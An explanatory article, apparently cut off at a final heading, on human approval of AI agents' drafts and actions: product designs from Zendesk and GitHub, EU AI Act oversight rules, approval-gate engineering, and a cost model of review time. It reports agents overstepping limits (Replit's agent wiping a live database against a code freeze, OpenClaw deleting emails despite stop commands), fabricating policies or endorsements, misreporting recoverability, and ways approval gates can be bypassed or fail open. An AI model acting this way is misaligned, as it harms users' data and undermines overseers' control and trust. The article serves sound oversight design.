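# Draft-then-review for AI agents: how much safety human approval adds and how much work it slows

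## What draft-then-review is and why agents often start in it

In draft-then-review, an AI agent prepares a piece of work, such as an email, a change to a program or a payment, and a person must approve it before it takes effect. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as email, a browser or a command line, to carry out a task in several steps. The reviewer can approve the work, correct it or reject it. Many companies run their agents this way at first and may relax the requirement later. The added safety depends on how many of the agent's mistakes the reviewer notices, and the main drawback is the time the reviewer spends.

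### One email, from arrival to sending

Suppose that a customer writes to an online shop: her parcel is ten days late and she wants a refund. The shop uses auto assist, a product of the customer-service software company Zendesk. Two of the company's manuals, Zendesk's *About auto assist* and Zendesk's *Using auto assist to solve tickets*, describe what happens next. They are vendor documents, so they are good evidence of the product's design and no evidence of how often its drafts are right. (They also use the word "agent" for the human support worker, never for the software.)

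The email becomes a ticket, Zendesk's word for a customer's case. The shop's administrator has already chosen which tickets get a suggested reply: those with a certain tag, those for which the software's confidence score clears a threshold, or both. The score reflects, among other things, whether the suggestion addresses the customer's problem and avoids invented information. To write the reply, the model reads the whole conversation, including the staff's internal notes, and uses the shop's written procedures and help articles. If it finds nothing relevant there, it can use similar tickets that staff have already solved. It can also look up the parcel's shipping status without further approval if the administrator has pre-approved that step. A refund changes data, and in most cases it still needs the worker's approval.

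The result is a draft, a finished piece of work that has not yet taken effect. It appears in the box where the worker would otherwise type. She can approve it, reword it, remove an attached action, or dismiss it and write her own reply. Clicking an icon shows the software's rationale and, if she has permission, some of the sources. Once she clicks Approve, the reply goes out under her name, and the customer does not learn that a model wrote it. When the customer answers, the software drafts again, but it stops after three dismissals in one conversation.

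An outside action is one with effects beyond the agent's own workspace, such as sending that reply, paying out the refund, or changing a live database. The gate is the technical barrier that holds a draft or an action back until someone approves it.

Three measures describe how well the arrangement works. The catch rate is the share of faulty drafts or dangerous actions that the reviewer stops or corrects. Escaped errors are those that pass review and take effect. If 50 of the shop's 1,000 drafts are faulty and the workers stop 40 of them, the catch rate is 80% and ten errors escape. Throughput is the amount of finished, usable work per hour or day.

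### Approving a draft, a step or a plan

"A human approves it" can mean that someone approved the finished work, a single step along the way, or the agent's intention before any work began. The reviewer knows very different things in each case.

A person who approves a finished draft sees more or less what the customer will get, though not always all of it. If auto assist suggests a macro (a stored standard reply) with an attachment, the attachment is sent even though the worker cannot preview it. The larger gap is that the worker may not know what the model relied on or failed to look up, and a wrong delivery date looks just like a right one. Auto assist displays its sources when they are procedures, public help articles or solved tickets, but it can also use sources it does not display. These include internal articles if the administrator has given the software access to them, and Zendesk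 warns that the resulting replies may reach customers who cannot access those articles. The worker approving the draft may be unable to tell that a sentence came from one.

A permission prompt is a request to approve one step, such as a single command, while the agent is working. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, needs approval for every file write and command-line instruction, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The reviewer sees the command but not necessarily everything it does, since a short command can start a long script, and she cannot judge from one step where the series is heading. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a critical review of research on agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) point out that a series of individually permitted calls can produce an outcome that is not permitted. At the shop, exporting a list of orders is routine, and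 so is attaching a file to an email. But if the agent exports the list and then emails it to the wrong address, it sends the customers' data to a stranger.

In plan approval, a reviewer checks the agent's plan before the agent starts work. For the late parcel, the plan might be to check the shipping status, refund the money if the carrier confirms the loss, and apologise. The reviewer can correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it, but she doesn't see whether the agent follows the plan or how it carries out the steps.

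Products mix these forms. In Auto assist, clicking Approve releases a draft if the suggestion is a reply, but permits a single step if it is a refund. Reviewers mix them too. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about their coding agents. The developers described oversight at four points: setting up rules and deny lists before giving the agent a task, joint planning, monitoring during the work, and reviewing the output. But several treated the plan as an accurate account of what the agent had then done, and used a check of the plan to replace part of their code review. "I just look at the plan," one said. Most never looked at the agent's reasoning on their own initiative while it worked.

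Twelve of the 17 participants and the researchers themselves worked for Microsoft, which sells coding agents. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and covered fairly small tasks, which the researchers suspect is why live monitoring seemed unnecessary. The study is therefore better evidence that people approve plans instead of drafts than of how common this is today.

### The case for starting supervised

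When the shop switches its agent on, nobody knows how often it will be wrong about this shop's parcels. A supplier can offer benchmark scores, but Zhu and Cai argue that any such score describes the whole configuration tested, which includes the model, the software around it (prompts, tools, permissions), the environment it acts in, and the person or institution that gives it the task. The shop has its own procedures and customers, so its configuration is different and its error rate probably is too. An agent that succeeds in a demonstration may also fail when it repeats the task. Zhu and Cai cite τ-bench, a test of agents in simulated retail and airline service, where consistent success over repeated attempts was well below success on a single attempt. If an agent handles each ticket correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, the chance of *k* correct tickets in a row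 is *p* to the power *k*. At 95% per ticket, the chance of twenty correct tickets in a row is about 36%.

The shop also can't take back a message once it is sent, and an apology may reach customers only after they have acted on it. In April 2025, users of Cursor, a coding tool made by the startup Anysphere, found that switching between devices logged them out. One of them asked customer support. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a reply signed "Sam" described this as expected behaviour under a new login policy. According to eWeek, the reply called the limit of one device per subscription a core security feature. The reply came from a chatbot, which had made up the policy. The story spread through developer forums, and users reported cancelling their subscriptions. One of the founders apologised publicly and said the company was investigating a bug.

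Whether a reviewer would have prevented all this depends on the reviewer. Some software companies do limit subscriptions to one device, so a new employee with forty tickets waiting might well have approved the email. The case shows only that nobody had the chance to stop it.

Loosening an agent's rules is also easier than tightening them. To let the agent do more, an administrator changes a setting. In Zendesk's auto assist, for example, administrators can pre-approve actions, which Zendesk says typically either gather information or are ones that workers regularly accept. To tighten the rules after an unsupervised start, the shop first has to find out that something is wrong, and it may find out from its customers. Zhu and Cai extend this idea to what they call justified delegation, in which an agent's scope grows only where evidence supports it, including evidence that failures get noticed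 and that recovery is safe. They offer this as a heuristic and don't claim experimental proof. Reviewers still have to spend hours gathering the evidence that would justify loosening the rules.

Part of that evidence comes from workers' corrections. If workers keep rewriting the paragraph about customs fees, the procedure for customs fees is probably bad. Zendesk advises customers to test each new procedure with a limited group of staff first, and to edit it when the suggestions are inaccurate. Procedures don't improve automatically, though. In January 2026, a Zendesk product manager wrote on the company's forum that administrators could not yet see workers' feedback on suggestions, and that logs of what the software suggested, who accepted it and what they edited would follow within weeks (Jakub14, 2026, *Agent feedback in Copilot auto assist*).

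Corrections also count only the errors that workers notice. If workers correct 4% of the drafts, the agent could be wrong 5% of the time with workers catching 80% of its errors, or wrong 20% of the time with workers catching 20%. The shop would be right to loosen its rules in the first case but reckless to do so in the second. The log of edits looks the same in both cases, so the shop can tell them apart only by separately checking drafts that workers approved.

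### The reviewer in name only

Critics of this arrangement complain that a reviewer who exists mainly on paper makes everyone else less careful, though they do not usually want the agent to act unsupervised. "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea," says a speaker quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. He adds that people do not always judge AI decisions well, partly because it is often unclear how a model reached its result.

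Automation bias and approval fatigue both support this complaint. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many requests for approval. According to Zhu and Cai, approval can also fail when the prompt is too technical for the person who gets it or arrives after the decision that mattered. They also warn that having a takeover button does not prove that a person is in control. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month before. The code would count as human-reviewed because he had reviewed every line and thought the lines "looked legit", yet he said, "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works."

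The shop's worker is in a similar position. The reply goes out under her name whether she studied it or glanced at it, so she is responsible for errors she had little chance of finding, while her manager believes that someone is checking. This is a serious objection to relying on review but a weaker objection to having it, because removing an inattentive reviewer does not make the agent's drafts any better. The main danger is that the shop will skip testing, or give the agent access to more accounts, because a person approves everything anyway. If that person catches few errors, the shop can end up worse off than if it had deliberately run a narrow agent without review.

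### Where draft-then-review has been the default

In medicine, electronic health record systems can draft replies to patients' messages for clinicians to edit and send. In software, the draft is usually a pull request, a proposed code change that someone reviews before it is merged into the project. GitHub built its 2025 coding agent around draft pull requests. Coding agents that run on a developer's own machine have relied more on permission prompts. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, calls its ask-every-time setting a safe default but acknowledges that users can't hand over a large task and walk away.

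Developers who tire of approval prompts can switch them off. Anthropic advises against doing so outside a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent can't affect anything beyond it. In 2026, some coding agents changed the default from approval by a person to approval by an automatic reviewer, a separate model or classifier that approves or blocks the agent's actions.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

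European law does not settle the choice between these defaults. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, covers human oversight of high-risk systems only. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) gives employment decisions, credit scoring and law enforcement as examples of high-risk areas. An agent that sorts job applications would probably fall into a high-risk area, but one that answers questions about late parcels normally would not.

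The article does not apply yet. In 2026 the European Union adopted an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, which postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, such as those above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates. A system already on the market by the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

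The AI Act, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Oversight must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, halt the system with a stop button or something similar, and remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier observe in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for this awareness unevenly between the companies that provide a system and those that deploy it.

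The article does not require a person to approve every output. Its closest requirement is for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. That rule has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. For other high-risk systems, trained staff who watch the system at work and can stop it may be enough, if the risks allow. Asking someone to approve outputs she cannot interpret would be hard to reconcile with the text.

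## How a draft is kept from taking effect until it is approved

An Approve button works only if developers build two properties into the system around the agent. The software must be unable to pay a refund before the shop's worker clicks the button, and after the click it must pay the same amount to the same customer that she saw when she approved it.

### From a goal to an exact action

UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides on agent software, compares two programs. One gives the agent the goal "fix grades and notify everyone" and full access to the live system. The agent decides whose grades to change and whom to email as it makes the changes and sends the emails, so anyone who approved the goal has approved whatever it decides. The other program prepares an exact action, validates it, gets a person's approval, verifies that nothing has changed, and only then executes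 the action.

To prepare the late-parcel refund, the agent writes down the full details: the order number, the amount, the card that will receive the money and the message to the customer. It also lists the conditions that make the refund correct, such as that nobody has already refunded the order. In the slides' own example, a make-up quiz, the request names the course, the quiz, the student, and the opening and closing times. Its two preconditions are that nobody has attempted the quiz and that the quiz is still unpublished.

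Ordinary program code then validates the request by checking that it has the required fields, that the order and customer exist, and that the agent is allowed to request refunds. A complete and accurate request can still break the rules, as when an agent without permission to publish grades asks to publish them. These checks keep invalid requests from reaching the reviewer, but they can't establish whether the parcel is lost.

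The reviewer now sees the request and chooses from options that depend on the product. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, ChatGPT Actions offers only allow or deny. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the reviewer edit the request before approving it.

When she approves, the software computes a digest, a short string of characters that would differ if any part of the request changed. It stores the digest with her name, the time, an expiry time (fifteen minutes later in the slides) and a random number that it will accept only once. The expiry time prevents anyone from using Monday's approval on Friday. The random number prevents a second payment if the connection drops and the program tries again, but someone then has to find out whether the first attempt went through.

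Just before executing, the software recomputes the digest from the request it is about to send and compares the new digest with the earlier one. It also rechecks the preconditions against the live system, because a colleague may have refunded the order in the meantime. If anything differs, it stops and prepares a new request for a new decision. *ZeroGate* (2026), a paper about this last check, warns that matching an approval to a stored copy of the rules is not enough, because they can both be out of date.

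After an action runs, the software keeps a receipt that shows who approved it and what it changed. For a refund, the evidence that the money moved should come from the payment provider, since the agent's report can be wrong.

*AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends passing an unanswered approval request to a second reviewer or falling back to a safe default, which usually means blocking the action. In AWS's workflow service, the workflow issues a token and pauses. An approval application shows the request to the reviewer and then returns the token with a yes or a no. If the token doesn't come back in time, the workflow follows its timeout rule, which a careless designer could set to let the action proceed.

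### Why the agent must not hold the credentials

In July 2025, SaaStr, a business community for software founders, was building an application with an agent from the coding platform Replit. On the ninth day, despite repeated instructions to freeze the code, the agent ran a command that wiped live records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies. It then falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data. According to the UT Austin slides, the freeze was only an instruction, which the model could ignore, and the credential (a password, key or token that lets a program act on an account) the agent used for development also opened the live database.

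An agent that holds the credential for releasing its own drafts can skip approval. It may do so by mistake, as at SaaStr, or because of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Anyone can try this on the shop's agent by sending the shop an email. The remedy is to give the credential to a separate program that uses it only after a valid approval. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) likewise argue that, for whole applications, the surrounding system should enforce the limits rather than rely on any agent's self-restraint.

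GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a strict form of this separation in Agentic Workflows, a product that runs agents unattended inside a software project's automation. The agent can read the project but cannot write to it, so it places its proposed changes in a buffer. Once the agent has finished, other programs discard any type of change that the workflow's author has not allowed, enforce limits such as three pull requests per run, and remove secrets from the text. Separate jobs with write permission then make the remaining changes. The token used for the agent's calls to its language model is also kept in a separate container that the agent cannot access.

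GitHub claims that even a fully compromised agent could not modify the project directly under this design, but the claim rests on the company's own description of its architecture, without an attack test. GitHub also acknowledges that the separation has a drawback, because coding agents need compilers, scripts and many of the machine's files to be useful. It therefore lets the agent see most of those files but change only a few.

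Taking the credentials away from the agent does not by itself add human review. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, the manual for the buffer, the write jobs can publish text or even merge pull requests automatically, and the configuration determines whether anyone reviews them first. If the project's owner wants a person to approve the changes, the agent cannot bypass that person because it lacks the credentials.

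### GitHub's rules for draft pull requests

GitHub's Copilot coding agent, called Copilot cloud agent in the company's current manuals, follows the same sequence with code. A developer gives it a task, such as fixing a bug. The agent works on a branch, a separate line of development that leaves the project's main version unchanged. GitHub lets it write to only one branch, usually one created for the task. Only people with write access to the project can start the agent, and GitHub doesn't pass it comments from anyone else.

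By default, automatic tools then check the code for security flaws, exposed passwords and unsafe third-party components, and GitHub's automatic reviewer also reviews the code. The agent tries to fix any problems they find. It cannot mark its draft pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it, so a human has to review and merge it.

The person who asked for the work cannot supply the required approval either. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that the requester's approval does not count towards the number a project requires, so another reviewer must approve. Otherwise a developer could have the agent write a change, approve it as if a colleague had written it, and get it into the product without a second person looking. The rule also covers agents that run on a schedule, because GitHub attributes their pull requests to whoever set up the schedule, and that person can't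 approve them. But if a project requires no approvals, the requester may be the only human who looks at the code.

GitHub also holds back workflows, the automated jobs that test a change, build the program or release it. By default, they do not run on the agent's code until someone with write access has looked at it and clicked "Approve and run workflows". GitHub treats the agent's code like code from an outside contributor to an open-source project, which might misuse the tokens and secrets that some workflows can access. The reviewer therefore has to inspect the code before she or the agent gets the results of the project's tests.

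In March 2026, GitHub gave project administrators the option to skip this approval. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* explains that waiting for a person slows down validating the agent's work and finding out whether tests pass. It says some projects may want to skip the approval "despite the risks", but GitHub still requires it by default. If a project skips this approval, a human must still review the pull request before merging it.

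GitHub has since relaxed other parts of the process. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot app launches as desktop home for AI coding agents* (2026) reports that the desktop app introduced in June 2026 includes Agent Merge, which can complete a merge if the developer allows it. Since September, administrators have also been able to let GitHub's automatic reviewer give an approval that counts towards the required number, though this setting is off by default. The rule that a human must merge applies to the cloud agent's draft pull requests, but not to every Copilot product.

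### Sorting actions by consequence and reversibility

Few teams want a person to go through all five steps every time an agent opens a file. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common solution. The system first blocks actions on a forbidden list, then allows those on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. Where an action belongs depends on whether anyone can undo it and how much damage it does if it is wrong.

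The table below follows the tiers in the UT Austin slides, except for the row on payments, which comes from AWS's guidance.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Typical control |
|---|---|---|
| Read a file or a log | Nothing to undo | Automatic, with limited credentials |
| Edit a file in the agent's own workspace | Yes | Automatic, with a record of the changes |
| Open a draft pull request | Yes, though colleagues will have seen it | Automatic, with a notice to someone |
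| Send an email, publish grades, release software | Only partly | One person approves the exact action |
| Delete live data | Often not | Two people approve, or staff use a logged emergency procedure |
| Send money | Often not | One or more people approve, possibly through a separate channel |

How hard a task is for the agent does not determine how much harm it can do. Rewriting a thousand lines of code in the agent's own workspace is difficult but harmless until someone merges the result, while deleting a database may take only one short command.

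AWS suggests a single reviewer even for low-risk changes, whereas under the rule in the UT Austin slides, an agent can edit its own working copy freely. Neither source includes measurements to support its rule. The UT Austin rule seems better for coding agents, which may edit the same file dozens of times before there is anything worth reviewing. AWS's rule makes more sense for a customer database, where there is often no working copy and a small change takes effect at once.

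If the categories used to sort actions are too coarse, the system stops safe actions along with dangerous ones, and if they are too fine, someone has to maintain a long list of rules. The type of action isn't always enough to judge the risk. AWS recommends also considering how often requests arrive, at what time and from where, so that a fiftieth refund within an hour could go to a person even if the first few did not.

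Sorting actions by risk should not depend on a language model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent, because an email that manipulates the agent could also cause the model to label a refund as low-risk. AWS recommends basing the final decision on fixed rules, with a model's assessment as an optional addition.

In July 2026, GitHub took a different approach with a preview feature for agents that label, assign and close issues (bug reports and requests). The German-language article *GitHub Governance für Agenten in Issues* (2026) explains that the agent rates its confidence in each action. The system applies high-confidence changes automatically and holds the others as suggestions. This is defensible for labels, since anyone can change a wrong label back. It would be a poor rule for refunds or emails to customers, because an agent can be confident and wrong. Cursor's support bot,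 for example, presented a login policy it had invented as fact.

### Side effects while drafting

A gate controls the release of a draft, but an agent can cause harm while it is still preparing one. Testing a code change requires running it. If the test workflow can read the project's secret keys, unreviewed code could send them to a stranger, and rejecting the pull request afterward would not get them back. On the settings page for the March 2026 option, GitHub warns that unreviewed code may gain write access to the project or reach its secrets.

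By default, GitHub holds the workflows until someone has looked at the code. It tells reviewers to check changes to workflow files especially carefully, because those changes affect what runs after approval. It also restricts the agent's internet access, which makes it harder for the agent to send anything out. A team that wants quick test results could run the tests without approval in a sandbox that holds no secrets, and keep the approval step for workflows that need secrets.

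Even an agent with no secrets could flood a project with pointless issues and pull requests that people would have to read or at least close. GitHub addresses this by limiting the number of pull requests per run.

### A draft altered after approval

Suppose an agent is making a payment on a web page and the reviewer approves the recipient shown on her screen. A script on the page can then change the recipient before the browser submits the form. Security engineers call this a time-of-check-to-time-of-use attack. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), which proposes a defence for browser agents, reports that the attack defeats simple human approval outright.

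Its remedy is to record the recipient and the amount at the moment of approval and compare them with the request that leaves the browser. If they differ, the system cancels the payment and asks the reviewer again. Because the comparison comes at the last moment, it catches a change to either detail no matter how or when the page made it. But it covers only the recorded details, so if the shop's developers also wanted to check the delivery address, they would have to add it to the record.

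Drafts also change for innocent reasons. In an exercise from the UT Austin slides, a program has approval to publish grades for 120 students, but one score changes before it publishes them. If the approval covers only the course and the number of students, the program will publish a grade that nobody approved. Including a digest of the score file in the approval lets the program detect the change and stop. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a similar safeguard for code. If someone adds new commits (saved changes) to a pull request after the automatic reviewer has approved it, GitHub withdraws the approval.

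Strict rules of this kind mean more repeat approvals. If a developer corrects a typo in a comment after the review, she has to ask for approval again, even though the program's behavior hasn't changed. A team can exempt some kinds of change, but it has to decide in advance which are harmless.

### An approval too vague to bind anything

A prompt that reads "Approve deployment" doesn't specify which version of the program will go out, to which machines, or when. The system can verify that someone approved a deployment, but it can't check whether that person approved the exact deployment it is about to run. The same problem arises if the shop's worker approves "process refunds for late parcels". She might have three small refunds in mind, while the agent has found forty, including a large one for a sofa.

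The remedy is to put the targets, values, timing and content into the request itself, in a form the reviewer can read. A digest is useful to the software, but a person can't learn anything from it. AWS also recommends showing the reviewer the agent's reasoning, the data it used and the likely consequences, with the key facts first so she doesn't have to search through logs.

Standing permissions create the same problem on a larger scale. Many products let a reviewer approve a type of action once and not be asked about it again, which is reasonable for routine actions. AWS recommends limiting each permission to a specific command, resource or form of request, and making it easy to revoke. It advises companies against permitting every future action of a given type, since this removes human oversight from the whole category. For example, permission to send any email is too broad to judge in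 advance, so a reviewer could instead allow only emails to a particular supplier about open orders.

### An approval that cannot stop execution

Stephanie Jarmak built a queue to hold her agents' most sensitive actions until she decided on them, but an audit found ways around it (Jarmak, 2026, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*). Some scripts failed open, meaning that when a component they needed was missing, they carried on as if the check had succeeded. Some commands also ran without the validation that the approval step was supposed to enforce. The system could therefore report that an approval step existed while letting actions bypass her.

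Another of her systems was supposed to require proof that a bug was real before an agent could change the code, but it too stopped enforcing the rule when one program was missing. These are one engineer's accounts of her own systems, and she does not claim to know how common such failures are. Such failures are easy to miss because a gate that has stopped blocking unapproved actions looks normal as long as the reviewer approves every draft.

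Jarmak proposes sending a real rejection through the gate to see whether the action stops. The test should also cover an edited request, a request that nobody answers and a missing component, and follow every path by which the action could reach the outside world. She recommends running it in an isolated environment, because a gate that fails on a live system will carry out the rejected action.

This test matters most for unattended agents, because a coding tool's permission prompts rely on someone being there to answer them, and nobody is there when a program runs every night. According to the UT Austin slides, when such a program contacts an outside service through its own code, the request also bypasses the coding tool's permission rules. The program therefore has an approval step only if its developers have built one.

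Even when the gate works, the agent can cause problems if it carries on while a draft awaits review. The shop's agent might tell the customer that her money is on its way while the refund is still in the queue. If the refund were then rejected, the worker would have to withdraw that promise. Pausing everything would avoid this, but one doubtful refund could then delay forty routine replies. Jarmak recommends deciding in advance how much stops during a review and which later actions must wait. For the shop, that would mean holding the refund and any message that mentions it while the agent continues with other customers.

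## How much harm review can prevent

Even when an approval gate works, the reviewer can stop a wrong action only if she notices the error, and some errors are far easier to notice than others.

### What a reviewer would have seen in recorded cases

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* described three incidents from the company's internal log of agent misbehaviour. In one, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are stored on a shared server. In another, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster. In the third, an agent tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a live product's database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness, meaning that the model took initiative in a way the user had not intended. The company sells this agent and published the examples to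 explain an automatic reviewer it had built. It does not say how many incidents the log contains, or whether a person had approved any of these actions.

A reviewer might well have stopped the branch deletion. In Anthropic's fuller account, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent listed the remote branches, built a search pattern and issued a delete command. A developer reading the command could have seen that it would delete branches on the shared server. But if the command contained only the pattern, she would have had to run a search to learn which branches matched.

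The other two are harder to judge because Anthropic does not publish the commands. An access token is obvious if it appears in the command, but not if it is in a settings file inside a folder the agent is copying. The same migration command can often run on a test database or the live one, depending on an address stored elsewhere, which the reviewer would have to look up.

Some errors outside coding would have been just as obvious to a reviewer. Semafor's *How I jailbroke an OpenClaw PR agent* reports on a team of seven agents, running on the open-source personal assistant OpenClaw, that were organising a networking event in March 2026. One of them placed a £1,426 catering order without approval, and anyone reviewing the order beforehand would have seen the price.

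False statements in an email can be much harder to spot. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents pursue open-ended goals with their own computers and internet access. Over two weeks in 2025, four Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most contained false claims, though only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had made up most of the addresses. One charity, Heifer International, had declined to use a benefits-screening tool the agents had built. In later emails, the agents described this refusal as an endorsement, and eventually claimed that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it worldwide.

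A reviewer would have seen nothing obviously wrong in that email's confident pitch, and would have needed Heifer's actual reply to catch the error. An agent's claim that it had followed a games channel "for years" would have been easier to catch. Checking only the first few emails could also have misled a reviewer. When the agents promoted a puzzle game, most of them were fairly accurate at first and began inventing things after five to ten emails.

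In March 2026, an engineer at Meta asked an internal agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted its answer on the company forum without approval. According to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, another employee followed the advice, and for nearly two hours unauthorised staff could access sensitive company and user data. Meta said that nobody had misused user data. If the engineer had reviewed the answer before it was posted, perhaps only testing the advice would have revealed the mistake. The employee who followed the advice knew it came from a bot. A Meta spokesperson told The Verge, in a report kept by the AI Incident Database, that this employee could have avoided the incident by knowing better or doing other checks.

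In another case there was no draft to review. Summer Yue, a safety researcher at Meta, told OpenClaw in February 2026 to suggest which of her emails to delete and to wait for her approval. According to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails*, she explained that her inbox was so large that the software condensed the agent's working history to make room and dropped her instruction. The agent then deleted and archived hundreds of emails while she repeatedly told it to stop. An approval step enforced outside the agent would have shown her the list before anything was deleted or archived. Its length would have alarmed her at once, but finding the few emails she needed to keep could have taken much longer.

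Somebody noticed these cases and made them public, so they can't be used to estimate how often review would work. But they show that finding an error can take a reviewer anywhere from a few seconds to as long as it takes to test a piece of technical advice.

### Escaped errors and the time spent checking

Let *q* be the draft error rate, the share of drafts that contain an error, and *s* the catch rate. The share of drafts that go out with an error is *q*(1 − *s*). With the online shop's earlier figures of 5% and 80%, that is 1%. A better agent with a draft error rate of 2.5%, or a better reviewer with a catch rate of 90%, would halve that to 0.5%.

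However, the two numbers are linked, because a reviewer who knows that the agent is rarely wrong has less reason to look hard. Lijo (2026) works out the consequences in *Counting the Bandages*. He is an independent researcher who also works on an AI software product, and he prepared the preprint with substantial help from Anthropic's Claude. The mathematics is older and easy to check by hand. It comes from search theory, the study of how to divide limited effort when looking for something, which B. O. Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy.

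Suppose that the shop's worker is looking for an error in a draft, and that every minute of looking has the same chance of turning it up if she hasn't found it yet. Call the mean time to find an error κ (kappa). The chance that she still hasn't found it after *V* minutes is exp(−*V*/κ), so her catch rate is

*s* = 1 − exp(−*V*/κ)

If κ is five minutes, she catches 63% of errors in the first five minutes, 86% within ten and 95% within fifteen. In each further five minutes she catches 63% of the remaining errors, so she finds fewer each time.

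An error she finds costs *R* minutes to repair. An error that escapes costs *c* minutes later on, for whoever has to deal with it. The expected cost of a draft, including her checking time, is therefore

*V* + *q* *s* *R* + *q* (1 − *s*) *c*

Now consider whether she should check for one more minute. The minute pays off only if the draft has an error that she hasn't found, which has probability *q* exp(−*V*/κ), and if she finds it in that minute, which has a probability of roughly 1/κ. She then pays for a repair instead of an escape, and saves *c* − *R* minutes. Another minute is worth spending as long as this expected saving is more than one minute:

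*q* exp(−*V*/κ) × (*c* − *R*)/κ > 1

Dividing both sides by (*c* − *R*)/κ gives a simpler rule. She should continue as long as the chance that an error remains is above a threshold, which Lijo calls *q*†:

*q*† = κ/(*c* − *R*)

If the agent's error rate is below *q*† to begin with, checking doesn't pay at all. If it is above, she should stop when the remaining chance of an error has fallen to *q*†. Setting *q* exp(−*V*/κ) equal to *q*† and solving for *V* gives the best checking time:

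*V*\* = κ ln(*q*/*q*†)

### A worked example

In Lijo's illustrative values, which are not measurements, an error takes an average of five minutes to find and ten minutes to repair, and it causes a loss of 600 minutes (ten hours) if review misses it. The threshold is therefore 5/590, or about 0.85%. If the agent makes an error in 5% of its drafts, that rate is 5.9 times the threshold, and the best checking time is 5 × ln(5.9), or about 8.9 minutes.

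In that time the worker catches 83% of the errors, and 0.85% of all drafts go out with an error. The expected loss per draft is about 14.4 minutes: 8.9 for checking, 0.4 for repairs and 5.1 for escaped errors. Without review, it would be 5% of 600 minutes, or 30 minutes. The table applies the same formulas to other checking times.

| Minutes of checking per draft | Catch rate | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts | Expected cost per draft (minutes) |
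|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 33% | 34 | 22.3 |
| 5 | 63% | 18 | 16.4 |
| 8.9 | 83% | 8 | 14.4 |
| 15 | 95% | 2 | 17.0 |
| 30 | 99.8% | 0.1 | 30.6 |

The worker doesn't need to find the best review time exactly, since stopping at five minutes or continuing to fifteen is only two or three minutes worse per draft. Spending half an hour on each draft would catch almost everything, but it would be slightly worse overall than no review.

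The result depends heavily on how hard the errors are to find. If the typical error took 30 minutes to find, as the false claim about Heifer did, the threshold would rise to 5.1%. An agent that was wrong 5% of the time would then be just below it, and the worker would do best to release every draft unread, including 50 wrong emails in every thousand. That is a reason to make errors easier to find, or not to give the agent that kind of work.

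### Why a more accurate agent saves time without reducing escapes

Suppose the shop switches to a better model and the draft error rate falls from 5% to 2%. The best checking time falls from 8.9 to 4.3 minutes, but the share of drafts that go out with an error stays at 0.85%. At an error rate of 1%, the worker should check for less than a minute, and the share is still 0.85%. It stays the same because she stops checking when the remaining risk reaches a threshold that depends only on κ, *c* and *R*, not on the agent's accuracy.

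The new model would help workers get through their drafts faster, but about as many customers would receive a wrong refund as before. Wrong refunds would begin to fall only when the agent's error rate dropped below the threshold. The best policy would then be not to check at all, so every error the agent made would get through. The shop would need hundreds of audited drafts without an error to know that the agent had reached that point.

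In this example, the catch rate falls from 83% to 58% when the error rate drops to 2%, and to 15% when it drops to 1%, even though the worker behaves sensibly in every case. A low catch rate is therefore weak evidence that a worker is careless unless we also know how often the agent errs and how much harm a missed error does.

The shop can still use the better model to reduce the number of errors that reach customers. If workers keep checking for 8.9 minutes when the error rate is 1%, 0.17% of drafts go out with an error they missed. The total per draft is then about ten minutes, which is more than the six that are possible but less than the 14.4 with the old model. A shop that thinks it has underestimated the harm to its customers could reasonably prefer this. Making errors easier to find also helps. If κ fell from five minutes to two and a half at the original 5% error rate, the best checking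 time would drop to 6.2 minutes and half as many errors would get through.

### Why over-trust looks faster but costs more

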